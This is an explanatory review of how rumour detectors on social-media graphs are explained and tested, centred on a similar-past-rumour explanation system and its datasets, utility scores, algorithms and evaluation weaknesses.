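# Explaining rumour verdicts from social-graph context: how the systems work, how they are tested and where they fall short

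## Rumours, verdicts and the social graph

A rumour is a claim that circulates before anyone has confirmed or refuted it. In *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media*, Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues (2015) followed two rumours that spread on Twitter in November 2014. One was that the singer Prince would play a secret show in Toronto that night, and some people queued at the venue. The other was that a museum in Bern would accept a collection of modernist art from the estate of a Nazi-era dealer's son. The first turned out to be false and the second true, but some rumours are never confirmed or refuted.

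Journalists and fact-checking sites such as Snopes settle rumours by hand, which is slow and leaves many unchecked. Computer scientists have therefore built detectors, which are trained models that label a post, a thread or a group of posts. The label is the verdict, whether a fact-checker or a model supplies it. Someone who sees only "false" beside a post cannot tell whether the detector chose that label because of a dubious source, sceptical replies or an accident of its training data. An explanation is meant to show the reason.

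### Two tasks under one name

Rumour detection separates rumours, which are claims still unverified at the time of posting, from other posts. Truth verification labels a rumour true, false or unverified. *Detection and Resolution of Rumours in Social Media* (Zubiaga, Aker and colleagues, 2017) makes these tasks the first and last of four steps. A system finds a rumour, collects the posts that discuss it, classifies each post's stance (whether it supports, denies, queries or only comments on the claim), and estimates whether the claim is true. In October 2014, for example, a Twitter user wrote that the footballer Michael Essien had caught Ebola. Detection should label that post a rumour, and verification should label the claim false. For the Bern museum claim, the correct labels would be "rumour" and "true".

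Much of the literature does not separate identifying a rumour from judging whether it is true. *Automatic Rumor Detection on Microblogs* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2018) defines a rumour as a story that authoritative sources have confirmed to be false. Its detector outputs 1 for a confirmed falsehood and 0 for anything else, so true and unresolved rumours are put in the same class as ordinary news. *Detection of Rumors and Their Sources in Social Networks* (Sattarov and Choi, 2025) defines a rumour as unverified information, but sets the task of separating rumours from "true information", which leaves no place for a true rumour. *Rumor Detection on Social Media* (2019) uses "rumor detection" to mean verification, and warns that inconsistent definitions make methods hard to compare. *LLM-Enhanced Multiple Instance Learning for Joint Rumor and Stance Detection* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025)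 explains the distinction but deliberately does not apply it.

An explanation needs different evidence for an "unverified" verdict than for a "false" one. A reply that asks for a source is decent evidence that a claim is unverified but poor evidence that it is false. Replies that agree with a claim are not much better as evidence that it is true, at least early on. In the 330 rumour threads that Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues analysed, users tended to support every rumour while it remained unverified, and readily denied the false ones only after someone had debunked them. An older study by Mendoza and colleagues, described in Zubiaga and Aker's survey, found that more than 95% of the tweets about seven true rumours affirmed them, while 38% of the tweets about seven false rumours denied them. This does not necessarily contradict the other finding, because Mendoza's team pooled tweets from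 the whole life of each rumour, including the period after the facts were out.

Verification is hard for people too. In *All-in-one*, Kochkina, Liakata and Zubiaga (2018) had a non-expert member of their team relabel the rumours from five large news events. That person agreed with the professional journalist on only 60–65% of them.

### One rumour as a graph

In an invented example, a new account posts that the tap water in a town called Riverside is poisoned and that the council is hiding it. The post includes the hashtag #RiversideWater and a link to a two-year-old newspaper article about contamination there. Reply A asks for a source, reply B promises to warn the neighbours, and reply C, posted under reply A, says that the water company's tests are normal.

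A social graph represents this as seven nodes (the account, the source post, three replies, the hashtag and the article) and six edges, one for each direct relation, such as "this account wrote this post" or "this reply answers that one". A full graph would also have nodes for the people who replied. In *Model-Agnostic and Diverse Explanations for Streaming Rumour Graphs*, Nguyen, Phan and colleagues (2022) give every node a type, which on Twitter is user, tweet, hashtag or link, and attach a list of features to each node and edge. A rumour is then a subgraph, meaning a selected set of nodes and the edges between them.

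Different detectors take different information from such a graph. Nguyen (2019) proposes most of the features below in *Graph-based Rumour Detection for Social Media*. The features for replies come from *Detect Rumors in Microblog Posts Using Propagation Structure via Kernel Learning* by Ma, Gao and Wong (2017).

| Part of the graph | In the Riverside example | What a detector can take from it |
|---|---|---|
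| Account | Four days old | Registration date, sudden changes in followers or posting rate |
| Source post | "Poisoned", "hiding" | Keywords, emotional style, number of reposts |
| Hashtag | Rare until today | Popularity, sudden jumps in use |
| Linked article | From a local newspaper | Credibility of the outlet, style, mentions over time |
| Edge from post to article | Two-year gap | Mismatches in date, place or event |
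| Edge from account to post | More alarmed than the account's few earlier posts | Mismatch with the account's usual style |
| Replies | A question, an endorsement, a denial | Wording, the replier's profile, delay after the source post |

Nguyen's own detector turns the features that change over time into anomaly scores. Each score is the fraction of past observations at least as high as the present one, so a low score marks something unusual. If the Riverside article drew at least as many mentions as today on only one of the past hundred days, its score is 0.01. One low score is weak evidence of a rumour, since a user at the centre of a harmless craze also gains followers overnight. The detector therefore searches for a connected group of nodes whose scores are jointly low, here perhaps the account, post, hashtag and article, and labels the tweets inside that group as the rumour. *Detecting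 Rumours with Latency Guarantees using Massive Streaming Data* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2022) adds an earlier step that takes less computation, matching incoming posts against small template graphs, such as a chain of reposts, and passing only the matches on for scoring.

Many detectors use only the propagation graph, the part of the social graph formed by one source post and its replies and reposts. Ma and colleagues model it as a tree with the source post at the root and an edge from each post to every direct response. Each node records the post's author, its words and how long after the source it appeared. The delay matters because the same sceptical question may point to a false rumour if it comes early and to a still unverified one if it comes much later. In the Riverside case, the propagation graph has four nodes, with replies A and B attached to the source and C attached to A.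 The article is not in this graph, so a detector with only this input cannot have used the article's age, and any explanation that gives the age as the reason for its verdict must be wrong.

### How a graph neural network combines the parts

A graph neural network computes a representation of each node by repeatedly combining it with those of its neighbours. *Part 1 : Message Passing*, a University of Edinburgh teaching exercise, breaks one round into steps: every node passes its features to its neighbours, aggregates those it receives and updates its own with the result.

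A toy version with one number per node shows the effect. The number represents doubt, and replies A and C start at 1 while the other five nodes start at 0. In each round, a node's new value is halfway between its old value and the average of its neighbours' values. The source post has five neighbours (account, hashtag, article, A and B), whose average is 0.2, so the first round moves the source from 0 to 0.1. Information travels one step per round, and reply C is connected only to A, so C has not yet affected the source. But C has kept A at 0.75, which raises the source to 0.125 in the second round. If C had expressed no doubt, A would have dropped to 0.5 in the first round and the source would have stayed at 0.1 in the second.

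A real network gives each node a long list of numbers, and training sets the weights it uses to mix these lists. To label a whole thread, it typically pools the nodes' lists into a single list for the graph, called an embedding, which the last layer converts into a verdict. Graphs with similar content and structure should have embeddings that are close together, which is useful for finding related rumours. The mixing also makes the verdict hard to trace. For example, the source post's 0.125 combines contributions from A and C, which can't be separated using that number alone.

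### Kinds of explanation, and what makes one good

Explanation systems differ mostly in what they show people. For the Riverside post, one system might retrieve similar past cases, such as an old scare about another town's reservoir, while another might summarise the three replies. Attribution methods score how much each part of the input contributed to the verdict and highlight the parts that score highest, perhaps reply C and the word "hiding". A counterfactual explanation gives a minimal change that would flip the verdict, such as removing reply C to change the label from false to unverified. Systems that retrieve evidence look outside the thread and might show the water company's published test results beside the claim.

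An explanation is useful to the extent that it improves a person's judgement or work, and faithful to the extent that it reflects what the detector relied on. It can have either quality without the other. Suppose the detector labelled the Riverside post false almost entirely because the account was four days old, but the explanation shows a reader three debunked water scares, each of which had recycled an old news story. She opens the linked article, notices the date and stops believing the post. The explanation helped her even though it had nothing to do with how the detector reached its verdict. Showing the account's age would have been faithful, but might not have helped her judge the claim about the water. Nguyen and colleagues, whose explanations consist of similar past rumours, acknowledge that even when two rumours have close embeddings, it is "not obvious to what extent the detection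 technique applied the same reasoning".

An unfaithful explanation can still help readers weigh a claim. But checking whether a detector has learned a bad rule, such as distrusting every new account, requires a faithful explanation, even if the public would find it dull.

Coverage is the share of rumours for which a system can give a usable explanation. A system can't summarise replies to a rumour that has none, or retrieve a similar past rumour if none exists. Researchers can measure coverage by counting the rumours a system explains, as long as they include its failures in the total. Measuring usefulness requires experiments with people. To check faithfulness, researchers can delete the reply that an explanation highlights, rerun the detector and see whether the verdict changes.

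### The datasets

Four public collections recur in this research: PHEME, Twitter15, Twitter16 and Weibo. (The similar-rumour method has further test collections, named Snopes, Anomaly and COVID-19.)

| | PHEME | Twitter15 | Twitter16 | Weibo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threads | 6,425 | 1,490 | 818 | 4,664 |
| Non-rumours | 4,023 | 374 | 205 | 2,351 |
| True rumours | 1,067 | 372 | 205 | no such label |
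| False rumours | 638 | 370 | 205 | 2,313 |
| Unverified rumours | 697 | 374 | 203 | no such label |
| Average posts per thread | 16 | 223 | 251 | 816 |

PHEME holds Twitter threads about nine news events, including the Charlie Hebdo shooting and the Sydney siege. Journalists who had tracked the events identified rumours among the widely retweeted posts and, once the facts were clearer, labelled each one true, false or unverified. The figures in the table come from Kochkina and colleagues, who released the extended version; older papers give smaller figures. Rumours about the same event often share a label. Of the 284 Ferguson rumours, 266 are unverified, and of the 229 about Prince, 222 are false, so a model could score well just by recognising the event. Kochkina and colleagues guard against this by testing on an event left out of training.

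Ma and colleagues built the Twitter15 and Twitter16 datasets, which use four labels, from two earlier collections. They kept source tweets with many retweets or replies, gathered the responses and took the labels from debunking sites such as Snopes. A tweet that denies a false rumour is labelled "true", so the label describes the tweet, not the rumour. Copies of the datasets also differ, which makes it risky to compare scores from different papers. Yang and colleagues list 1,308 claims for Twitter15, while the original has 1,490, and all 182 missing claims are true rumours.

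The Weibo set comes from the Chinese microblogging service Sina Weibo, whose community management centre publishes debunked posts. *A Gradient Tree Boosting based Approach to Rumor Detecting on Sina Weibo* (2018) counts 2.7 million users and 3.8 million comments in it. The set has two labels, rumour and non-rumour, and "rumour" means a confirmed falsehood. *CED* (2018) describes a larger collection made by the same method. Its non-rumours come from threads that nobody had reported to the centre, so they could include falsehoods that went unnoticed.

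Thread length differs enough between these sets to affect any measurement of coverage. The smallest thread in Twitter15 has 55 posts and the smallest in Twitter16 has 81, so a method that depends on replies will nearly always have some to use. PHEME is closer to typical social media. Its 138 threads about the Bern art collection contain 179 tweets in total, so at least 97 of those threads have no replies.

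## Explaining a rumour by showing similar past rumours

A system can explain why a detector flagged the Riverside post by showing earlier rumours that resemble it, such as a scare about a reservoir that also began with a new account and an out-of-date news story. Nguyen and colleagues built a system that finds such cases automatically. The detector outputs the new rumour as a subgraph of accounts, posts, hashtags and links. The system compares this subgraph with rumours the detector found earlier and shows the user a few of them, with the number set by the operator. The examples should resemble the new rumour but differ from one another, because near-identical examples teach the reader little more than a single one.

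The system treats the detector as a black box and uses only its output. It works with any detector that outputs subgraphs, so engineers can retrain the detector without redesigning the explanations. Many other methods find examples by feeding altered inputs to a model and recording how its verdict changes. Nguyen and colleagues object that outsiders often have no access to the model, and that some models take minutes or hours to make one prediction.

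This independence means that the examples may not reflect the detector's reasons. Suppose two detectors flag the same Riverside subgraph, one because the account is four days old and the other because of the word "hiding". Both verdicts get the same examples, which can't accurately explain both. The store of past cases also contains only posts that the detector labelled as rumours. If the detector wrongly flags a genuine warning from the water company, the system will look for past rumours that resemble the warning, and any it finds will make the mistake look justified. Similar posts that the detector had cleared might help a reader notice the error, but the system never retrieves them.

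### The case for examples

In Nguyen and colleagues' main example, a user with 10,000 followers posts a tweet that links to a year-old article, and someone who became the user's friend a day ago quickly retweets it. Some past rumours have the same structure, so a reader who sees them side by side can work out the pattern. Investigators could use such patterns to find groups of fake accounts, compare how rumours spread or trace a rumour to its source.

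Nguyen and colleagues prefer examples to rules because rumours depend on human perception, which discrete rules capture poorly. Yet the pattern in their illustration is a rule, roughly "a popular account, a brand-new friend, an old article and a fast retweet". Readers who have to find the rule from examples may notice something the designers never thought to encode, but they may also settle on the wrong pattern. The researchers concede that some users will find it hard to generalise from real cases. They consider adding synthetic cases for comparison, but worry that these would overload people.

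Nguyen and colleagues object that feature-based explanations, which list important features such as the account's age and a few suspicious words, leave out how the parts of a rumour connect. This is a fair criticism of plain lists, but other methods do highlight parts of a graph. They object to those methods because they describe the deep learning model instead of the rumour and work only with the kind of model they were designed for. However, an engineer who wants to know what a detector has learned needs a description of the model. Nguyen and colleagues also reject counterfactuals, because these show what would change a verdict and not what led to it, and they regard user comments as too subjective to explain a whole rumour.

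Experiments with people give these arguments mixed support. Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, asked healthy volunteers to imagine that they had type 1 diabetes and to decide on insulin doses with advice from a simulated system. One group of about 15 people saw if-then rules with the advice, a second group of similar size saw two past situations, one where the same advice had proved correct and one where different advice had, and a third saw no explanation. Those who saw rules were better at naming the factor behind the advice, while those who saw examples did no better than those who saw no explanation.

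In a further experiment, the system's advice was wrong a third of the time. People who saw examples followed the advice more often than people who saw no explanation, but they did not make significantly more correct decisions. The experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit because the groups were so small, and dosing insulin is very different from judging rumours. But the volunteers saw a case on each side of the decision, while the similar-rumour system shows only cases on the side of its verdict. I would therefore expect its users to be, if anything, more inclined to agree with it.

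*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) reviews two later experiments with mixed results. In one, on predicting people's incomes, when the AI was right, participants who saw examples were more accurate than those with no AI help, though much of that gain may have come from the AI's prediction rather than the examples. In the other, on stock trading, people accepted wrong but confident AI advice more often when it came with examples than when it came with rules or features.

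### Measuring how alike two rumours are

Readers want to see past rumours whose graphs differ slightly from the new rumour's, as well as exact copies. A search for exact copies alone would miss most of the useful cases, so the system needs a similarity score between 0 and 1, written sim(s, q), for a past rumour s and the new rumour q (the query). Nguyen and colleagues allow several measures of similarity.

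The simplest similarity measure uses the maximum common subgraph, the largest piece that two graphs share. In the toy example, two nodes or edges match if they have the same type and the same features. The query and a past rumour called s₃ share five nodes and five edges, and differ in two nodes and four edges, so their similarity is 10/16, or 0.625. Of the other past rumours, s₄ also scores 0.625, s₂ scores 0.273 and s₁ scores 0.238.

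A measure called Graphsim extends this by pairing up the nodes of two graphs and comparing their types. Graph edit distance counts the changes needed to turn one graph into the other. For example, deleting reply C from the Riverside graph takes two edits, one for the node and one for its edge. All three measures are slow on large graphs, so the full system compares embeddings instead.

The operator also sets a threshold, γ, and the system ignores any past rumour whose similarity to the query is below it. A higher γ can reduce coverage. If γ is 0.7, the toy query has no usable examples. If γ is 0.5, only s₃ and s₄ remain, and they are identical.

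### Scoring a set of examples

To balance resemblance against variety, Nguyen and colleagues give each possible set of examples, S, a score that they call its utility. The content-based version is:

content-based utility = 2 Σ sim(s, q) − λ₁ Σ Σ sim(s, s′)

The first sum adds up how closely each example resembles the query. The double sum adds up how closely the examples resemble one another, counting every pair twice. The number λ₁ sets the size of the penalty for repetition. At λ₁ = 0, the system would take the k closest matches.

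Checking every possible set is impractical, since 1,000 candidates yield about 2.6 × 10²³ different sets of ten. The system can instead use a greedy algorithm, which starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the candidate that raises the utility most until it has k examples. Choosing ten examples from 1,000 candidates this way takes at most 10,000 utility calculations.

A standard theorem guarantees that the greedy set has at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the highest possible utility. The theorem has two conditions. An example must never add more to a large set than to a smaller set inside it, which is true here because a larger set can only increase the penalty. Adding an example must also never lower the utility, and this is true only if λ₁ is small. A new example s changes the utility by

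2 sim(s, q) − 2λ₁ × (total similarity of s to the examples already in the set).

Every candidate's similarity to the query is at least γ, so the change can't be negative if λ₁ is at most γ divided by the largest total similarity that any candidate has to the others. Nguyen and colleagues impose this limit when they define the utility.

### The toy example, recalculated

Nguyen and colleagues' worked example breaks the limit. It compares a duplicate pair of past rumours, s₃ and s₄ (similarity 1), with a varied pair, s₃ and s₂ (similarity 0.467). With λ₁ set to 1, they obtain a slightly higher utility for the varied pair (1.58) than for the duplicate pair (1.5). But they multiply the two similarities in the penalty (1 × 1 and 0.467 × 0.467), whereas their formula adds them.

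The figures below are recalculated from the printed formula and do not appear in the paper. The duplicate pair has a utility of 2 × (0.625 + 0.625) − 2λ₁, or 2.5 − 2λ₁. The varied pair has a utility of 2 × (0.625 + 0.273) − 0.934λ₁, or 1.796 − 0.934λ₁.

| λ₁ | Duplicate pair (s₃ and s₄) | Varied pair (s₃ and s₂) | s₃ alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.273 | 1.95 | 1.54 | 1.25 |
| 0.66 | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.25 |
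| 1 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 1.25 |

The varied pair still wins at λ₁ = 1, and by a wider margin than in the paper. It wins only if λ₁ is above about 0.66, however, and the guarantee does not allow such a high value. For s₂ to be a candidate at all, γ can be at most 0.273. Since s₃ and s₄ have a similarity of 1, the limit on λ₁ is then at most 0.273 as well, and the formula prefers the duplicates. (If the double sum counted each pair only once, the varied pair would need a λ₁ above 1.32.)

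The last column shows the problem with raising λ₁. Whenever it is large enough for the varied pair to beat the duplicates, s₃ alone beats both pairs, because the penalty for a second example outweighs its benefit.

Even if the store held fifty copies of s₃, the greedy algorithm would choose all of them before s₂. Within the limit, the penalty on any candidate is at most 2γ, so another copy of s₃ always adds at least 1.25 − 0.546 = 0.704 to the utility, while s₂ adds only 0.546 even with no penalty. The penalty can still affect the order of candidates that resemble the query about equally, but it can't put a much less similar rumour ahead of a duplicate. Raising γ permits a larger λ₁, but it also removes the less similar rumours that would have added variety.

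An operator could give up the guarantee and use λ₁ = 1 anyway. If the greedy algorithm had to return two examples, it would then choose s₃ and s₂, as Nguyen and colleagues intended. The operator could instead remove near-copies before selection. Nguyen and colleagues do not report the λ₁ they used in their experiments, so it is hard to know how varied the examples in those experiments were.

### Variety of node types

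The second version of the score, modality-based utility, rewards a different kind of variety. A modality is a type of node or edge, such as a user or a hashtag, and this version favours past rumours that involve many types:

modality-based utility = Σ sim(s, q) + λ₂ Σ sim(s, q) × cov(s)

Here cov(s) measures how many types a past rumour covers. The paper calls this "coverage", which is different from the share of rumours a system can explain. Each type present in the rumour adds 1, and a missing type can add a fraction if the social graph contains a node of that type similar enough to one in the rumour. The number λ₂ sets how much the types matter.

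If λ₂ is 0.5 and only node types are counted, a past rumour with a similarity of 0.6 that involves just users and tweets scores 0.6 × (1 + 0.5 × 2) = 1.2. One with a similarity of 0.5 that also has a hashtag and a link scores 0.5 × (1 + 0.5 × 4) = 1.5, so it ranks higher despite being less similar. That could suit the Riverside post, where the old article is an important part of the story. Multiplying by sim(s, q) keeps an irrelevant rumour from ranking high just because it has many node types.

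This score can't prevent repetition, because it evaluates each example separately. If two identical rumours each have four node types, both get the maximum score. Scoring examples separately does make selection easy, because sorting the candidates and taking the top k gives the set with the highest total score, without approximation.

Nguyen and colleagues also propose a hybrid utility, which adds the two scores. It makes duplicates harder to avoid because it counts resemblance to the query three times instead of twice but leaves the penalty for repetition unchanged. In the toy example, if all the past rumours cover the same types, the varied pair scores higher only if λ₁ exceeds 0.99.

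### From node embeddings to a rumour embedding

The full system avoids slow graph comparisons by turning each rumour into an embedding, a list of only eight numbers by default. It first trains a graph neural network on the whole social graph. Nguyen and colleagues adapt the usual message passing to social media in three ways.

The model applies different weights to a message depending on the types of its sender and receiver, so it processes a message to a tweet from its author differently from one from a hashtag. Each node adds up its incoming messages, whereas a common alternative is to keep only the largest value. If ten replies each send a doubt value of 0.5, the sum is 5, but the largest value is 0.5, the same as for a single reply. The update also includes edge features, such as the two-year gap between the Riverside post and the article it links to.

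Training uses no rumour labels or verdicts. It adjusts the weights so that nearby nodes of the same type have similar embeddings, and nodes of different types with no close connection have dissimilar ones. A network could meet this goal almost perfectly by giving all users one embedding and all tweets another, so meeting it does not show that the embeddings capture finer resemblances. In the paper's tests, however, the embeddings closely tracked the slower graph measures.

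The system embeds a rumour by running the trained network on the rumour's own nodes, with messages passing only between them, and averaging the resulting node embeddings. An alternative version averages edge embeddings. Each edge's embedding is the mean of the embeddings of its two nodes, so a node with many connections counts more.

In the Riverside graph, the source post has five of the twelve edge ends, so it receives 5/12 of the weight in the edge version, compared with 1/7 in the node version. If each node's embedding is just the "doubt" number from the earlier message-passing example, then after two rounds the source post is at 0.125, reply A at 0.65, reply C at 0.875 and each of the other four nodes at 0.05. The node average is 0.264. The edge average is slightly lower, at 0.25, because it gives more weight to the source post, which has a low doubt value.

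Averaging is fast but discards information. One furious denial among calm replies can produce the same average as several mildly sceptical replies, although message passing preserves some of the structural difference between the two cases.

The system then compares two rumours by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Under the usual rescaling, embeddings at right angles score 0.5, so a threshold chosen for the common-subgraph measure would be far too lenient here. Because only the angle matters, the system can scale every embedding to the same length and store them in a standard search index, which finds the nearest ones without checking all of them.

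### Keeping explanations up to date

New rumours arrive constantly, and the greedy algorithm must start again each time the store changes. Nguyen and colleagues therefore describe two algorithms that improve an existing set by swapping examples in and out. One goes through all the candidates several times. The other processes each new rumour once and either swaps it in or discards it.

| Algorithm | Candidates it must store | Guaranteed share of the highest utility |
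|---|---|---|
| Greedy | All that pass the threshold | 63% |
| Repeated swaps | All that pass the threshold | 50% |
| One-pass swaps | Only the current k examples | 25%, and only for modality-based utility |

The one-pass rule replaces an old example with a new one if the swap would raise the set's total utility to more than β times its current value. The 25% guarantee assumes β = 2, so a single swap must more than double the total. Suppose the set holds ten weak examples with a utility of 0.1 each, and the system then finds a perfect match with a utility of 1. Swapping it in would raise the total only from 1 to 1.9, so the system rejects it. The system would also reject nine more perfect matches, which would leave the set with a tenth of the highest possible utility. The guarantee therefore can't hold for the rule as Nguyen and colleagues print it. A rule that compared each new example only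 with the one it would replace would have accepted all ten perfect matches.

One-pass swapping also needs a fixed query, but users may ask about any rumour. The system therefore groups the rumours into clusters and stores a set of examples for the central rumour of each cluster. This is quick, but the stored examples are chosen to resemble the central rumour, not the one the user asked about. For the Riverside post, the nearest centre might be a rumour about contaminated food, whose examples may not include any old news stories. When a cluster's centre changes, the system has to select its examples again from scratch.

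New kinds of rumour can also make the embeddings outdated. To detect this, the system records the distance from each incoming rumour to a fixed group of reference rumours, and a statistical test checks whether the pattern of these distances has changed. If it has, the system updates the network with a few extra rounds of training, which is faster than retraining it from scratch. Updating the network keeps the similarity scores current, but it can't supply relevant examples of a kind of rumour that the store has never held.

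The retrieval step does not depend on the subgraphs being rumours. In *Example-based explanations for streaming fraud detection on graphs*, Nguyen, Phan and colleagues (2023) later applied the same type of explanation to fraud.

### Showing anomalies in exRumourLens

Members of the same team took a different approach to presenting explanations. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *exRumourLens*, describe a system for tracking and auditing potential rumours as they emerge. Their complaint about existing alerts is that these classify a rumour after the fact, often once the damage has been done. (RumorLens, by Wang et al. (2022), is a separate system despite the similar name. It is an interactive tool for examining suspected rumours, and one of its views summarises where they occur.)

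exRumourLens gives users several views of what is unusual about a potential rumour. Some concern local anomalies, which involve a single entity such as a user or a post. Others concern global anomalies, which involve a connected group of entities. Phan and colleagues presented the system in a four-page conference paper, but the views probably draw on the anomaly scores and the search for connected groups in Nguyen's detector.

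For the Riverside post, a local view could show the four-day-old account and the sudden interest in the old article. A global view could show that the post connects the account to the article. An auditor would need both views, because a suspicious group can include ordinary members. In Nguyen and colleagues' work on fast detection, the search can add an element with an ordinary score to the group if enough of its neighbours have anomalous scores. Someone who saw only the group might blame an ordinary user for a rumour that others had spread.

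These views are closer to a faithful explanation than similar past rumours are, because they show anomalies that the system computed when looking for rumours. They also don't require a similar case in the store. But a score that compares an account with its own past depends on the account's history, and the Riverside account has only four days of history.

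## Tests of the similar-rumour method on Snopes, Twitter and COVID-19 data

Nguyen and colleagues tested their system on three real collections (Snopes, Anomaly and COVID-19) and on simulated rumours. They measured whether the examples help a classifier, whether the embeddings match slower measures of similarity, how fast the system runs, how well it handles changing rumours and how highly its examples score on the utility formula. None of the tests involved people reading an explanation.

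### Snopes: a graph of search results

The Snopes collection was originally data for automatic fact-checking. *Credibility Assessment of Textual Claims on the Web* (Popat, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2016) used 4,856 claims that Snopes had checked by February 2016, of which 3,579 were false and 1,277 true. Popat and colleagues counted "mostly true" as true and "mostly false" as false, and left out claims with ratings in between. They then searched Google for the text of each claim and saved up to 30 results, excluding Snopes's own pages, for a total of 133,272 pages.

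In 2017 the same team used a trained classifier to keep only the pages with at least one passage that supported or refuted the claim, which left 80,421 pages from 23,260 websites. Nguyen and colleagues report the same two figures, so they evidently used the 2017 version, which anyone can download from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics' *Web Credibility Analysis* page.

The Snopes graph has stories, web pages and websites as nodes. An edge links a story to a page if the search engine returned that page for the story. If Snopes had checked the Riverside claim, the graph would contain nodes for the claim, about 17 pages that discuss it (the average for the collection) and the websites that published them. It would not contain the four-day-old account's link to the post, or who replied to whom. Results on Snopes therefore can't show whether the method captures how rumours spread between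 users, although this spread was the team's main reason for preferring graphs to lists of features.

The choice of pages is also a weakness. Hanselowski, Stab and colleagues (2019) object in *A Richly Annotated Corpus for Different Tasks in Automated Fact-Checking* that a search engine, rather than fact-checkers, chose the pages, so many are unrelated to the claim and important ones may be missing. The 2017 filter should have removed some of the irrelevant pages, but it judged a page's stance correctly only about 77% of the time and could not add pages the search had missed.

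Some of the pages also reveal the verdict. When Popat and colleagues looked at their model's mistakes, they found that many well-written articles from reputable sites mentioned a false claim to report that someone had denied it. Such articles may not exist when a rumour first appears, which is when a detector would be most useful.

Nguyen and colleagues describe the stories as labelled "rumour or non-rumour", but the original labels are false and true. Presumably they treat the false stories as the rumours. *DeClarE* (2018), which presents a fact-checking model and uses the same data, describes all the stories as rumours, some true and some false. That description fits the definition used here, and under it a classifier that separates the two groups is verifying rumours, not detecting them.

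### Anomaly and COVID-19

The Anomaly collection is much closer to the social graph in the Riverside example. Nguyen took 1,022 rumours that Snopes had investigated between May and November 2017 and gathered the Twitter activity around them, roughly 3,900 tweets per rumour. The rumours span some 20 subject areas, the largest being politics and crime, and the period includes the mass shooting in Las Vegas. Nguyen and colleagues credit the data to *From Anomaly Detection to Rumour Detection using Data Streams of Social Platforms*, a 2019 paper on the same detector.

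One of the rumours concerns a tweet about President Trump sending 140 helicopters to Puerto Rico, which Snopes rated a mixture of true and false. Popat's team would have dropped that claim, so "rumour" means different things in the two collections. Both collections are biased in the same way, because they contain only rumours that Snopes's editors thought worth checking.

For COVID-19, Nguyen and colleagues combined several existing datasets. The largest, from the news data company Aylien, is mostly news coverage. The others include labelled posts connected with AAAI, an AI conference. The team does not explain how it joined the datasets into one graph, how many rumours the result contains or who labelled them.

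| | Snopes | Anomaly | COVID-19 (Aylien part) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rumours | 4,856 stories, true and false | 1,022 | Not reported |
| Main content | 80,421 web pages | 4 million tweets | 1.7 million news items |
| Users | None | 3 million | 136,847 |
| Hashtags | None | 28,893 | 215,657 |
| Outside sources | 23,260 websites | 305,115 linked articles | 440 news sources |
| Period | Up to February 2016 | May to November 2017 | November 2019 to July 2020 |

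### Simulated rumours

The team also generated rumours with standard spreading models. In infection models, borrowed from epidemiology, an infected user passes the rumour to each neighbour with some probability, and in some versions can recover. In the independent cascade model, each new believer gets a single chance to convince each neighbour. In the linear threshold model, a user believes the rumour once the combined influence of believing neighbours passes a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, two neighbours with an influence of 0.3 each can together convince someone whom neither could convince alone.

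Simulation lets researchers control how a rumour spreads, which they can't do with real collections. But Nguyen and colleagues assigned user and post features from the real data to nodes at random. If a simulated rumour links to a year-old article, it does so by chance, so these tests can't show whether the system finds meaningful patterns like the one in the team's main example.

### Classifying rumours with the help of the examples

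Nguyen and colleagues argue that a good explanation should also help detect rumours. To test this, they trained a new graph neural network to classify a graph using the k examples retrieved for it. The network compares the graph with each example, uses the similarities to set how much weight each part gets, and then labels the graph. They measured its F1 score as k rose from 1 to 25.

On simulated rumours, F1 was low with very few examples, rose quickly and levelled off at around ten examples, at similar values for all the models of spread. On the real collections, it rose more slowly. The team suggests that real rumours have more varied structures, so a classifier needs more examples to learn them.

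These results show that the examples contain information a classifier can use. The team reports no comparison with randomly picked past rumours, so the results don't show whether the system chose the examples well. Twenty-five random rumours would also give a classifier more information about rumours than one would. The team also reports no comparison with the k most similar rumours chosen without a penalty for repetition, which would have tested whether variety helps.

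The classifier could also succeed without using anything like a reason. The store contains only rumours, so a new rumour will usually have close matches in it and an ordinary post will not. A classifier could therefore do well by measuring only the distance to the nearest example. The team's two-dimensional plot of the Anomaly embeddings makes this plausible, since rumours form several clusters that lie apart from the non-rumours. (The team takes the separate clusters as an argument for showing varied examples, which is reasonable if a rumour lies between two clusters, but less so if it sits in the middle of one.) Someone who sees the Riverside post beside an old reservoir scare can compare the two stories, which gives them a different kind of information from a measure of how close the posts are.

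F1 scores on Snopes can be misleading. Popat and colleagues calculated that labelling every claim false gives an F1 of 0.85 on the false claims, because it catches all of them and is right 74% of the time. Their best model scored only 0.79, even though it could tell true claims from false ones. Nguyen and colleagues do not specify which class their F1 refers to, so even a high score could mean little.

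The number of examples the classifier needs is also a problem. The team assumes that people can handle about 15 items at once, but each item here is a whole graph. Fifteen graphs of 16 nodes, the query size in one of the speed tests, contain 240 nodes in total. A journalist with a deadline can't compare that many, although a neural network can do so easily.

### Whether the embeddings preserve similarity

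Comparing embeddings instead of whole graphs works only if similar graphs have similar embeddings, so the team checked the embeddings against the three slower measures using Pearson's correlation. This is 1 if two measures rise together in a straight line, 0 if they have no linear relation and −1 if one falls in a straight line as the other rises. Edit distance counts the differences between two graphs, so the similarity between good embeddings should have a correlation near −1 with it.

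| Slower measure | Pairs of graphs in the test | Snopes | Anomaly | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum common subgraph | Random pieces of the social graph, size 15 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Graphsim | Random pieces of equal size | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Graph edit distance | A piece and a copy with one to seven edges removed | −0.95 | −0.93 | −0.96 |

The correlations are strong and similar across three very different collections. Nguyen and colleagues think edit distance correlates best because, like the embeddings, it depends on the whole of both graphs, while the common-subgraph measure depends only on what they share. The way they made the pairs may matter as much. For edit distance, they took everything within two steps of a random node, then removed a few edges to make the second graph, so the two graphs in each pair were nearly identical. The test shows that an embedding changes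 steadily as edges are removed from a graph, but not that embeddings rank unrelated rumours sensibly.

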